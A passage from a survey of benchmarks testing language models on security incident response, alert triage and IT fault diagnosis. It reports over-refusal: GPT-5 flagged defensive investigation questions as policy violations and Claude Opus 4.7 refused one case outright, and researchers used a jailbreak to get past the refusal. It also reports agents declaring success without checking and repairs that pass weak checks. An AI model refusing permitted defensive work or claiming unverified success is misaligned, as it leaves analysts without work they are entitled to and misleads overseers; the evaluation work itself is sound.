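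Security experts broke the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. Each checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and tracing its cause) and up to two for a correct and complete repair. Three language models from different companies graded the reports. They gave the same score on roughly three-quarters of checkpoints, and on a sample their grades correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. This is stronger evidence for an LLM judge than most benchmarks provide, though the comparison used one expert.

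All 23 models were better at detection than at planning repairs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on repair. The models typically proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping the malicious program, but left out later ones, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the machine's normal services still worked.

Models also had trouble with persistence mechanisms, the changes an attacker makes to survive a restart or a clean-up. They averaged 58.8% at detecting these, compared with 75.4% for malicious files, processes and network addresses. In one case, the attacker guessed a password, installed a cryptocurrency miner and set up three ways for it to start again. If a clean-up plan removed only two of them, a trained responder might notice, but a small-business owner would see the miner disappear and reasonably conclude that the machine was clean.

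A conventional disk scanner did much worse, detecting 2.1% of the persistence mechanisms. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 written procedures from an experienced response team, its detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, so scores from a bare setup may understate what a well-designed product can do. But with the procedures, GLM-5.1's detection fell by 12 points on one machine.

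### Progress across model generations

The table compares earlier and later models under the same test. The Claude Opus rows cover the nine SecRespond machines that both versions completed.

| Test and measure | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, average credit | GPT-4o | 0.293 | GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Jajodia and colleagues, questions answered | GPT-4o | 57.9% | GPT-5 | 80.7% |
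| Jajodia and colleagues, questions answered | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, detection | Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, repair plan | Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, repair plan | Kimi K2.5 | 50.7% | Kimi K2.6 | 43.0% |

Claims about the limits of these models have quickly become outdated. GPT-4o scored 56.3% on ExCyTIn-Bench with worked examples, up to three attempts per question, and software that told it when an answer was wrong. Microsoft (2025) reported in October that new models were getting close to that score but not passing it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 soon passed it without any of those aids. Those two models date from late 2025, and the SecRespond results from July 2026, so the strongest models of December 2026 may well do better than any in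 the table.

On SIABench, GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4% and answered 14.9% wrongly. GPT-5 did better overall, but nearly all of its failures were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than a model giving up if the person using it can't check the answers.

Models also refuse some investigations. GPT-5 flagged SIABench's defensive questions as violations of its usage policy, and the researchers could finish the test only by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused on every attempt at one SecRespond machine, which held a self-spreading malicious software package. Wang and colleagues left that machine out of the model's average. If they had counted it as zero, the model would have dropped from first place to eighth on detection.

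### Exposure in training data

Models may have trained on SIABench's exercises and their published solutions, as they may have on the public HDFS and Blue Gene/L logs. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions, removed names and renamed the files, but the evidence inside the files stayed the same, so a model might still recognise an unusual address or malicious script.

The SIABench study also tested the models on exercises published after their training data ended, all based on network traffic. On seven of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions and GPT-4o answered 37%, down from 69% and 51% on the benchmark's own network incidents. The study concluded that earlier exposure to the benchmark's incidents had little influence, since Claude stayed ahead. But Claude could have stayed ahead even if exposure had raised both models' scores. The comparison can't show whether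 the scores fell because the models hadn't seen the new exercises or because those exercises were harder.

GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four even newer exercises, close to its SIABench score. This is only weak evidence that its SIABench score didn't depend on having seen the exercises in training, because GPT-4o got 15 of the same 20, well above its usual level, so the newer exercises were probably easier. The researchers couldn't run this check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model, because its training data was so recent that they couldn't find enough newer exercises with verified answers.

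Wu and colleagues argued that models were unlikely to have seen their test in training because it was new. That argument is weaker for models trained after they released the material. Their thousands of practice questions also cover the same eight attacks as the test questions, so training a model on them could teach it facts about the test, even though the researchers tried to limit the overlap.

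The easiest SecRespond machine had been attacked through a well-known flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the models' familiarity with that flaw. Analysts rely on such knowledge too, and it is useful whenever the same flaw turns up again. But the scores are little evidence of how a model would handle a flaw that nobody has described yet.

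### What a high score would justify

A high score on these tests would be a good reason to let a model write log queries and draft a timeline for an analyst who will read the case anyway. The analyst can open the log entries behind each claim, and a bad query wastes only a few minutes. A high score would also be a reason to test the model on the centre's own past incidents, as Deason and colleagues recommend, because their benchmark scores don't predict performance on another organisation's data.

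Results on these benchmarks would not justify letting a model decide that a machine is clean. Every machine in SecRespond and every system in the SIABench investigations had been compromised, so a model that always assumed an attack would never raise a false alarm on them. SIR-Bench includes harmless cases, but 60% of its cases are attacks. If only 1% were attacks, as in the earlier worked example, an agent with the same reported error rates would raise about 27 false alarms for every attack it caught.

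Small error rates also add up over an investigation. A SIABench incident has about nine questions. If mistakes were independent, a model would need to answer nearly 99% of questions correctly to get every answer right in 90% of incidents. Some mistakes matter more than others, but missing even one compromised account can let the attacker return.

The SecRespond judges graded written repair plans, so the scores don't show what would happen if somebody ran the commands. A centre should first try the commands on a copy of the machine, because a plan could remove every trace of the attacker and still take down the company's website.

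## Tests of whether models can decide which alerts to close

Benchmarks such as ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval test whether models can work out what happened in an attack that somebody has already recognised. Triage comes earlier, when nobody knows whether an alert belongs to an attack. Several recent studies tested language models on that decision, and the share of alerts from attacks that the models closed ranged from almost none to more than half across set-ups. The choice of model explains only part of this range. Much also depends on the evidence the model sees, its instructions about errors, and which alerts it may close.

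### Five ways to organise one model

In October 2026 Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test built on a single simulated four-day attack. They replayed the recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. An agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, look up a user or an address, count alerts by type and look for unusual bursts of activity. Then it must escalate the alert or close it. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

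The researchers used the same model, GPT-4.1, in five ways:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one in the light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes questions that would check its verdict, answers them and may change it.

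Some of the counts below follow from the rates and totals in the paper.

| Approach | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 109 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 67 | 70.2% | 69 |

The simplest approach did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst.

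These miss rates are for individual alerts, and an attack can still be detected after several of its alerts are wrongly closed. All 225 alerts came from one attack, so an analyst who received any of the 67 that Chain-of-Verification escalated could have discovered it. An attack that sets off only one alert would be missed if the model closed that alert.

### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three habits. The first was that the agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign of safety, even though a search can miss an attack by covering the wrong hour, for example. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

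Across the five approaches, agents closed an alert 1,148 times without having found a single record. They were right 937 times, or 82%. Since 82% of all the alerts in the sample were harmless, closing an alert after an empty search was no safer than closing one at random. But most of the wrong closures, 391 of 602, came after the agent had found at least one record.

The agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. With Self-Refine, they changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and making 79 correct verdicts wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, they corrected 25 errors and made 132 correct verdicts wrong. Self-Refine mostly led them to escalate harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification led them to close many attack alerts they had been about to escalate. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the agents had retrieved no new record, so they had only reinterpreted the evidence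 they already had.

A review helps only if more than half of its changes are right. About 90% of the first verdicts were correct, so an agent that changed verdicts at random would have been right about one time in ten. In the two reviews, about one change in six was right, which is better than chance but still made the verdicts less accurate overall.

The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. Ideally, they would search harder before closing one, because a wrong closure can do harm. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

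### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed a new agent, AIDA, to counter these habits. It divides the work as follows:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence to look for, requests up to five searches and commits to a written verdict.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches. It adds the results to a record that no later step can overwrite, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
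3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict against the challenge. It can decide or ask for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. To close an alert, it needs a positive harmless explanation or a reasonably complete search.

One alert concerned a user's sign-ins to the mail server. The Strategist found seven successful sign-ins from one address within three minutes and called them an attack, reasoning that no person signs in that often. The Adversary objected that there were no failed attempts or outside addresses. It added that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace, and the Judge correctly closed the alert.

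With GPT-4.1, AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with the 18.0% that came from the attack. It cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest approach cost under 2 cents. Attacks would be much rarer in a real security operations centre. At the 0.01% base rate that Yang and colleagues found, the same error rates would produce about 120 false alarms for every attack alert caught.

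The debate between AIDA's roles did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge never requested a second round, and all 31 times it overruled the Strategist, it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist had flagged for escalation.

A smaller experiment on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 but raised only one false alarm, using more than five times as much text. The Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms, but the fall in missed attacks came from the Strategist's instructions and the way it received evidence.

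According to those instructions, a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation. The instructions also state that for scans and other single-step events, the alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the alert is harmless. The experiments don't separate the effect of this advice from that of AIDA's other changes. It would be useful to test Direct-Prompt with the same advice.

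### What a two-rule filter would score

As noted earlier, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those rules would have these scores:

- Recall = 220 ÷ 225 = 97.8%.
- False-negative rate = 5 ÷ 225 = 2.2%.
- Precision = 220 ÷ 220 = 100%.
- Share of alerts escalated = 220 ÷ 1,247 = 17.6%.

The filter outperforms AIDA on all four measures without examining any log entries. The comparison is unfair, because nobody could choose those rules without seeing the labels. The filter would also be of little use elsewhere, because broken links and mistyped addresses constantly cause such errors on ordinary websites, and it would never detect the use of a stolen password.

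By this calculation, at most five of Direct-Prompt's 91 wrong closures can have involved any rule other than the one for web errors, so missing 40% of attacks in effect meant closing 40% of alerts about web errors. Closing one of those alerts can even be correct under the commercial centre's rules described earlier. But these web errors came in sweeps, with one source trying many addresses on the same site, and a search for similar alerts around the same time should often have revealed the sweep. The agents had the tools for that search, so they did fail, though on one narrow kind of alert.

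The evidence for AIDA is equally narrow. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts about website scanning, but only one of the other five alerts, which were about a scan of the network's services and an intruder gaining extra privileges. The researchers had also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. Advice to trust the content of a scanning alert is sensible, but on this test it has nearly the same effect as the filter.

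A second simulated attack, which included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning, provides better evidence. Using the same instructions, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged two of the 317 harmless ones. But 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and the researchers tested only AIDA on them.

A fairer comparison would use a simple method that does not depend on knowing the labels. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts using five general assumptions. An alert scores higher if its rule has a high severity, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occur on the same machine within a short time, if its type is rare, or if it does not recur at regular intervals. The method needs no training and almost no computing power.

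Averaged over eight data sets, the combined score ranks a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. One of the data sets comes from the same family of recordings that Tsegai and colleagues used. Uetz and colleagues recommend their method as a baseline for language-model triage, and it would have been a harder test for AIDA than the five approaches AIDA beat.

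### False alarms closed and attacks lost

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used a language model as the last step of a longer process. He simulated a company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Conventional software first combined weak signals about each person, device or service into alerts. A language model then read each alert with its supporting events and decided whether an analyst should see it.

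In one simulated run with a day and a half of scored activity, the conventional software detected 39 attacks. Canale counted an attack as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Who decides | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
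| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, so a centre that measured only the reduction in workload would judge them a success. But without limits they also hid between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from analysts. Gemini 4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, so the age of the model does not fully explain the errors in ALERT-BENCH, although Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting.

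The limits in the third row allowed the model to close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the conventional software had scored the risk below 0.9. Canale's final design sent rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and the model handled the rest. The conventional software also linked related accounts and machines, so that one attack raised alerts in several places.

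Over three simulated periods, this design detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 decided whether analysts saw the other 25 and dismissed none of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision, bringing the total to 4 of 48, or about 8%.

The model had not become more accurate at judging alerts. In the first three periods it still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that the model left open. A real attack might not leave so many traces. The simulation also supplies complete logs and about 49 attacks a day, far more than 200 employees would normally face. A triage model cannot catch an attack that never raised an alert, and the conventional software found only 14 of 81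 attacks of types for which nobody had tuned its rules, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types.

Canale also trained a small model to do the triage, and the attempt shows how easily the cost of errors can go wrong. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, it earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack alert. Sending an attack alert for review earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm for review earned nothing. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, then on average:

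- Closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.
- Sending it for review earns 0.5*p*.

Closing therefore scores better on average whenever *p* is below 0.4. A centre that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a needless review would want a threshold of about 0.01. The model closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types before this training and between 43% and 86% after it, across all six runs. Canale suggests that the scoring may explain the increase but could not test this directly. A larger penalty for closing attacks had mixed results.

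Attackers can influence some of the text that a triage model reads, so error rates from tests without such interference may be too low.

### When the software finds the evidence

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, left less to the model's judgement in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) by writing a fixed sequence of steps. The model first picks from a short list of ready-made log queries and chooses words for a text search. Software runs the searches, and the model summarises the results in a second request. In a third request, the model gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, and can also send the case back once for more evidence.

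The test used four small models and two half-hour periods from the same web server, one during an attack that included password guessing and one without any attack. In both cases, the alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Each model handled each period 100 times, with the workflow and without it.

| Period and set-up | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, without the workflow | 0 of 400 | 136 | 264 |
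| Attack, with the workflow | 370 of 400 | 7 | 23 |
| No attack, without the workflow | 0 of 400 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack, with the workflow | 2 of 400 | 226 | 172 |

Two-thirds of the verdicts in the first row were "uncertain", which would normally send the case to a person. Most of the wrong "benign" verdicts came from one model, Gemma 3, which gave that answer every time. These results qualify two claims in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, which reported the row as a complete failure to flag the attack and attributed the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model.

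The models also had different evidence in the two set-ups. With the workflow, they could find 286 failed sign-ins for a single user in another log. Without it, they saw only a summary of network alerts, so "uncertain" was a sensible answer.

The 100 runs repeat a single case, so they measure how consistent the models are but provide little evidence about other attacks. The instructions also told the models to look for repeated sign-in failures, a clue well suited to this attack.

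GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 runs with the workflow, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs without an attack. A security operations centre using it would have missed no attacks in this test, but its analysts would still have had to review every false alarm. Analysts could resolve those cases, whereas a person at home who asks whether a warning is serious and is told "uncertain" has nobody to pass it to.

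SIABench, by Jajodia and colleagues, includes 135 network alerts in addition to its incident investigations. Of these alerts, 55 are true and 80 are false, and each comes with a recording of the relevant traffic. The model has tools to examine the recording and must say whether the alert is true.

| Model | True alerts recognised (of 55) | False alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
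| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

These are the best results of any triage test here, but the task is also the easiest, because the model doesn't have to work out where to look. For 100 of the alerts, the traffic came from a public collection that keeps harmless and malicious recordings in separate files, so a model could often succeed by judging whether the whole file looked like an attack. Getting 80 out of 80 correct is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would be far too high for a centre where one alert in 10,000 matters.

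### Why organisation changes the results so much

How a system is organised seems to matter mostly because it determines what evidence the model has when it decides. ALERT-BENCH offers the clearest comparison, since it kept the model, alerts and tools the same. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found at least one record for 120 of the attack alerts. Of these alerts, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79, so they judged similar evidence in a similar way. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found nothing. AIDA ran a search that found nothing in only 10 of its 225 attack investigations, while each of the five approaches did so in at least 97.

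Separate reviewers also help, mainly with false alarms. All 31 of the AIDA Judge's changes were correct, whereas most of Self-Refine's were wrong. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the Judge and let the Adversary decide, false alarms in the 300-alert experiment rose from one to nine, which suggests that an agent assigned to object shouldn't also make the final decision.

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on investigations from working security centres. Their system sends each alert to specialised agents that follow written criteria, such as two sign-ins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

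Wei and colleagues also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they define that rate over alerts the system judged to need no action, where an error would normally be a missed attack. So it is unclear whether false alarms or missed attacks became rarer.

A well-organised system still needs a capable model. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five freely downloadable models, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 for Qwen3.5 9B, a model of almost the same size. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack alert, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Extra rounds of investigation corrected seven errors and introduced none for one model, but corrected 18 and introduced 33 for Llama 3.1 8B. A security operations centre that replaces the model in a tested system would have to test the whole system again.

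## Benchmarks of fault diagnosis and repair in IT systems

When a website breaks down, engineers have to find the faulty component and repair it. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks. In tests on recorded data, the better models now name the faulty component in most cases, although they often skip the check that would confirm the diagnosis. Fewer tests cover repair, and success rates range from more than three-quarters of faults to almost none.

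### From a fault to a test question

A large website consists of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. Most of the tests below use Kubernetes, software that starts services on a group of machines, restarts them after crashes and directs requests between them. Kubernetes users call each running copy of a service a pod.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, followed one case from an online shop in detail. A customer's request goes from the website's frontend to the cart service, which asks the inventory service about stock. The case became a test question as follows:

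1. Somebody broke one component on purpose. The inventory service's network address no longer led to any of its pods.
2. The symptoms spread up the chain. Nothing accepted the cart's requests to inventory, so the cart returned errors, and these appeared on the frontend. Inventory reported no errors because no requests reached it.
3. The researchers collected metrics, logs and traces from before and during the fault, and removed any sign of the tool that had caused it.
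4. An agent receives these data and a list of components, and must name the one at fault. "Inventory" is right and "cart" is wrong.

One agent took 31 steps in a database to solve the case. It counted failed requests by service, which pointed to the cart service. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines recording failed connections from the cart to inventory. Finally, it checked inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

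A fault is hard to diagnose when the service that caused it shows no obvious symptoms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in older public data sets, the faulty service instead has the most prominent symptom, so a simple correlation is enough to find it.

Kubernetes can hide a planned fault, for example by moving a program to another machine. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked that each fault in *Cloud-OpsBench* took effect, and discarded 46 of the 800 planned faults because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. This makes the test fair, but it also removes intermittent faults, which are among the most troublesome in practice.

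### Scores on ITBench-AA and OpenRCA

ITBench is IBM's collection of IT automation tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called ITBench-AA, which has 59 Kubernetes incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol leads its current leaderboard (*ITBench-AA Benchmark*) with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. At the launch in May 2026, the best score was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7 (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA*, 2026).

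For each incident, a model submits a list of causes and scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. In one incident, a network rule blocked all traffic to the frontend. A model that named only the rule would score 1, one that named the rule and the frontend would score 0.5, and one that named only the frontend would score 0. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 56.2% therefore means that it found every cause in at least 56.2% of its attempts and gave exactly the right list in at most 56.2%.

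Longer investigations did not produce better scores at launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) explains that models that investigated too long tended to add side symptoms, or the tool that had injected the fault, to their lists of causes. A real outage has no such tool, so some of the lost points come from the artificial setting.

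OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, has 335 failures from three companies' systems. A model gets a point only if every detail it gives about the cause is right. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a single result, 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 new cases. On average, the models gave the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases and at least one correct service in 76.0%. A model can therefore score very low on a strict measure even when it usually points an engineer to a correct place to start.

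### Right answers without evidence

Fang and colleagues knew the cause of each failure, so they could trace how it led to the visible symptom. The models named a correct service and linked it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5% of cases. In another 14.5%, they named a correct service without showing how it had caused the problem. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in data systems, calls such answers lucky guesses.

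Cloud-OpsBench has 754 fault cases from two demonstration websites, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. The agent uses tools such as log searches, which return stored results so that every agent is tested on the same incident. It must name both the faulty component and the type of fault. GLM-5.1 had the highest joint accuracy on the shop, at 0.78, and GPT-5 had the highest on the ticket site, at 0.68.

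For each case, the researchers also defined the facts that would confirm the cause. In one case, the shop's currency service looked for pods with two labels, and its pods had only one of them. Four facts count:

- *M*₁: the service has no working pods behind its address.
- *M*₂: the service looks for both labels.
- *M*₃: the pods lack one of the labels.
- *M*₄: the configuration file shows both sides of the mismatch.

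The evidence is complete if the agent establishes *M*₁ and either *M*₄ or both *M*₂ and *M*₃. An agent that finds *M*₁ and *M*₂ but never looks at the pods' labels meets half of the second requirement. Its coverage is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and its evidence counts as incomplete even if its answer is right.

GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each site, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked full evidence. The researchers checked 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without looking for its source. In 22, it had guessed from ambiguous evidence, and in the remaining 5, it had found valid evidence that the scoring rules did not count.

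The 73 cases are less worrying than the 22, because an experienced engineer might also stop at a revealing error message. But guessing is easier in the test than at work, because the agent receives a list of the possible fault types. In one case, a service's response time had risen from 2 to about 4,000 milliseconds. The model correctly chose "artificial delay" from the list without opening the program's code, so anyone repairing the service would still have to find the line that caused the three-second pause.

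GPT-5 solved 89% of the medium-difficulty cases on the ticket site but none of the hard ones. The hard cases were slowdowns in which every service looked healthy and no message identified the cause. The best of the 11 models solved only 29% of the hard cases. Several of these models, including GPT-5, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How investigations go wrong

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 traces, here meaning step-by-step records of an agent's work on ITBench incidents. They used a classification called MAST, which has 14 types of failure in three groups:

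- **System design:** the agent repeats steps, forgets earlier parts of the conversation or doesn't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment:** it fails to ask about something unclear, wanders off the task, or plans one step and carries out another.
- **Verification:** it stops too early or declares success without a proper check.

| Model | Traces | Share of true causes found | Failure types per failed trace |
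|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Some of these failures did little harm. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful traces. An engineer, too, may have good reason to check the same metric twice. Other failures were more common when the agent failed. Poor verification was 52% more frequent in Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces than in its successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of its traces, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

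Sebin and colleagues call the second kind "fatal", but comparing failed and successful traces can't show what caused the failures. A difficult incident could cause both a poor check and a wrong answer. The article is also inconsistent about poor verification, which it first describes as fatal and later lists as recoverable.

The three models used the same agent software, so the differences in their results come mainly from the models. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures in 1,675 runs into 12 types. According to Bi and colleagues, they traced the recurring errors to the design of the agent rather than to the model. If so, changing the design should reduce those errors.

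### Simple setups and hand-built agents

In October 2026, Bi and colleagues compared eight designs for diagnosing faults, using 90 cases from eight public data sets. Three were simple setups that left the reasoning to the model, and five were published agents that followed procedures, stages or roles their designers had fixed in advance. The table shows how often each design listed a true cause first in its answer, averaged over up to three mid-priced models.

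| Setup | How it investigates | Cause named first |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The model writes its own analysis programs | 77.2% |
| Database agent | The model writes its own queries | 72.8% |
| Single request | Fixed rules select evidence and the model answers once | 65.3% |
| FoA, the best published agent | The model works within written procedures | 53.3% |
| NSigma, the best method without a language model | A formula finds the largest unusual rise in a metric | 38.9% |
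| mABC, the weakest published agent | Several roles follow the chain of requests and vote | 15.6% |

The best single result was 88.9%, by GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex.

The inventory case suggests why the hand-built agents did worse. FoA chose a general procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it wrongly identified the cart as the source of the fault. mABC followed failing requests down the chain and also stopped at the cart, because inventory was no longer receiving requests that could fail. NSigma missed the fault because its formula detects increases, and inventory's traffic had fallen.

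The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the published agents. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of them from their descriptions. FoA was designed for alerts that state the kind of fault, which this test withheld from every method. FoA and Codex both scored 70.6% on the 17 cases with all four kinds of data. Nobody has yet removed the fixed steps from one of these agents to see whether it improves.

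*OpenDerisk* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of specialised agents with more than 3,000 daily users at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The paper reports that the system was more accurate than others. The number of users shows that people find it worth using, but not that it is accurate.

The finding seems to conflict with the evidence from alert triage, where AIDA's separate roles and the fixed workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues both improved results. But those designs seem to have helped mainly by giving the model useful evidence, whereas FoA's procedure kept the model from seeing the logs in the inventory case. The fixed workflow also used small models, which may need more guidance.

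The simple setups also had some structure. In the single-request setup, which beat every published agent, fixed rules chose all the evidence. *EviRCA* (2026) divides the work similarly, with ordinary software extracting the evidence and a language model doing only the final reasoning. Bi and colleagues left EviRCA out because it needs a hand-written adapter for each system.

Structure can also help by catching mistakes. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations and used the recurring errors to design a guard, DiagGuard. It raised accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Written guidance had less consistent effects in Cloud-OpsBench. Runbooks based on past successes raised one model's accuracy on the shop from 0.76 to 0.82 and lowered another's from 0.70 to 0.63.

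### Repair in a live system

ITBench-AA, both versions of OpenRCA and Cloud-OpsBench use recorded data, so the agent can't repair anything or make anything worse. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a running system with 90 different problems. The agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system with real commands. Software checks whether the fault has gone and whether the system has recovered, including whether users' requests succeed.

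Agents diagnosed the fault in 38.1–72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4–78.5%, depending on the agent and model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded at both most often when using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 60.7% of runs.

Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, had the highest repair rate with the same model. It repaired 78.5% of the problems, but both correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. This can be acceptable, since Google's engineers also restore service before they look for the cause. But Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

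SREGym's scores do not count harm done during those attempts. If an agent took the shop's checkout offline for five minutes and then restored it, the final check would still record a success.

A weak check can also pass a repair that fixes nothing. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that just kept restarting pods could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, because the restarts cleared the alert but left the defect in place. This weakens Sebin and colleagues' advice to accept a cleared alert as proof of success.

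Unrelated disturbances made diagnosis worse for every agent. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when they had already seen evidence of the real fault. Stratus's repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, but Claude Code's barely changed.

Faults below the application level were also hard to diagnose. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the errors to the application in every run. They never checked the disk's health readings, which failure-prediction models have used for years.

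### Many faults at once

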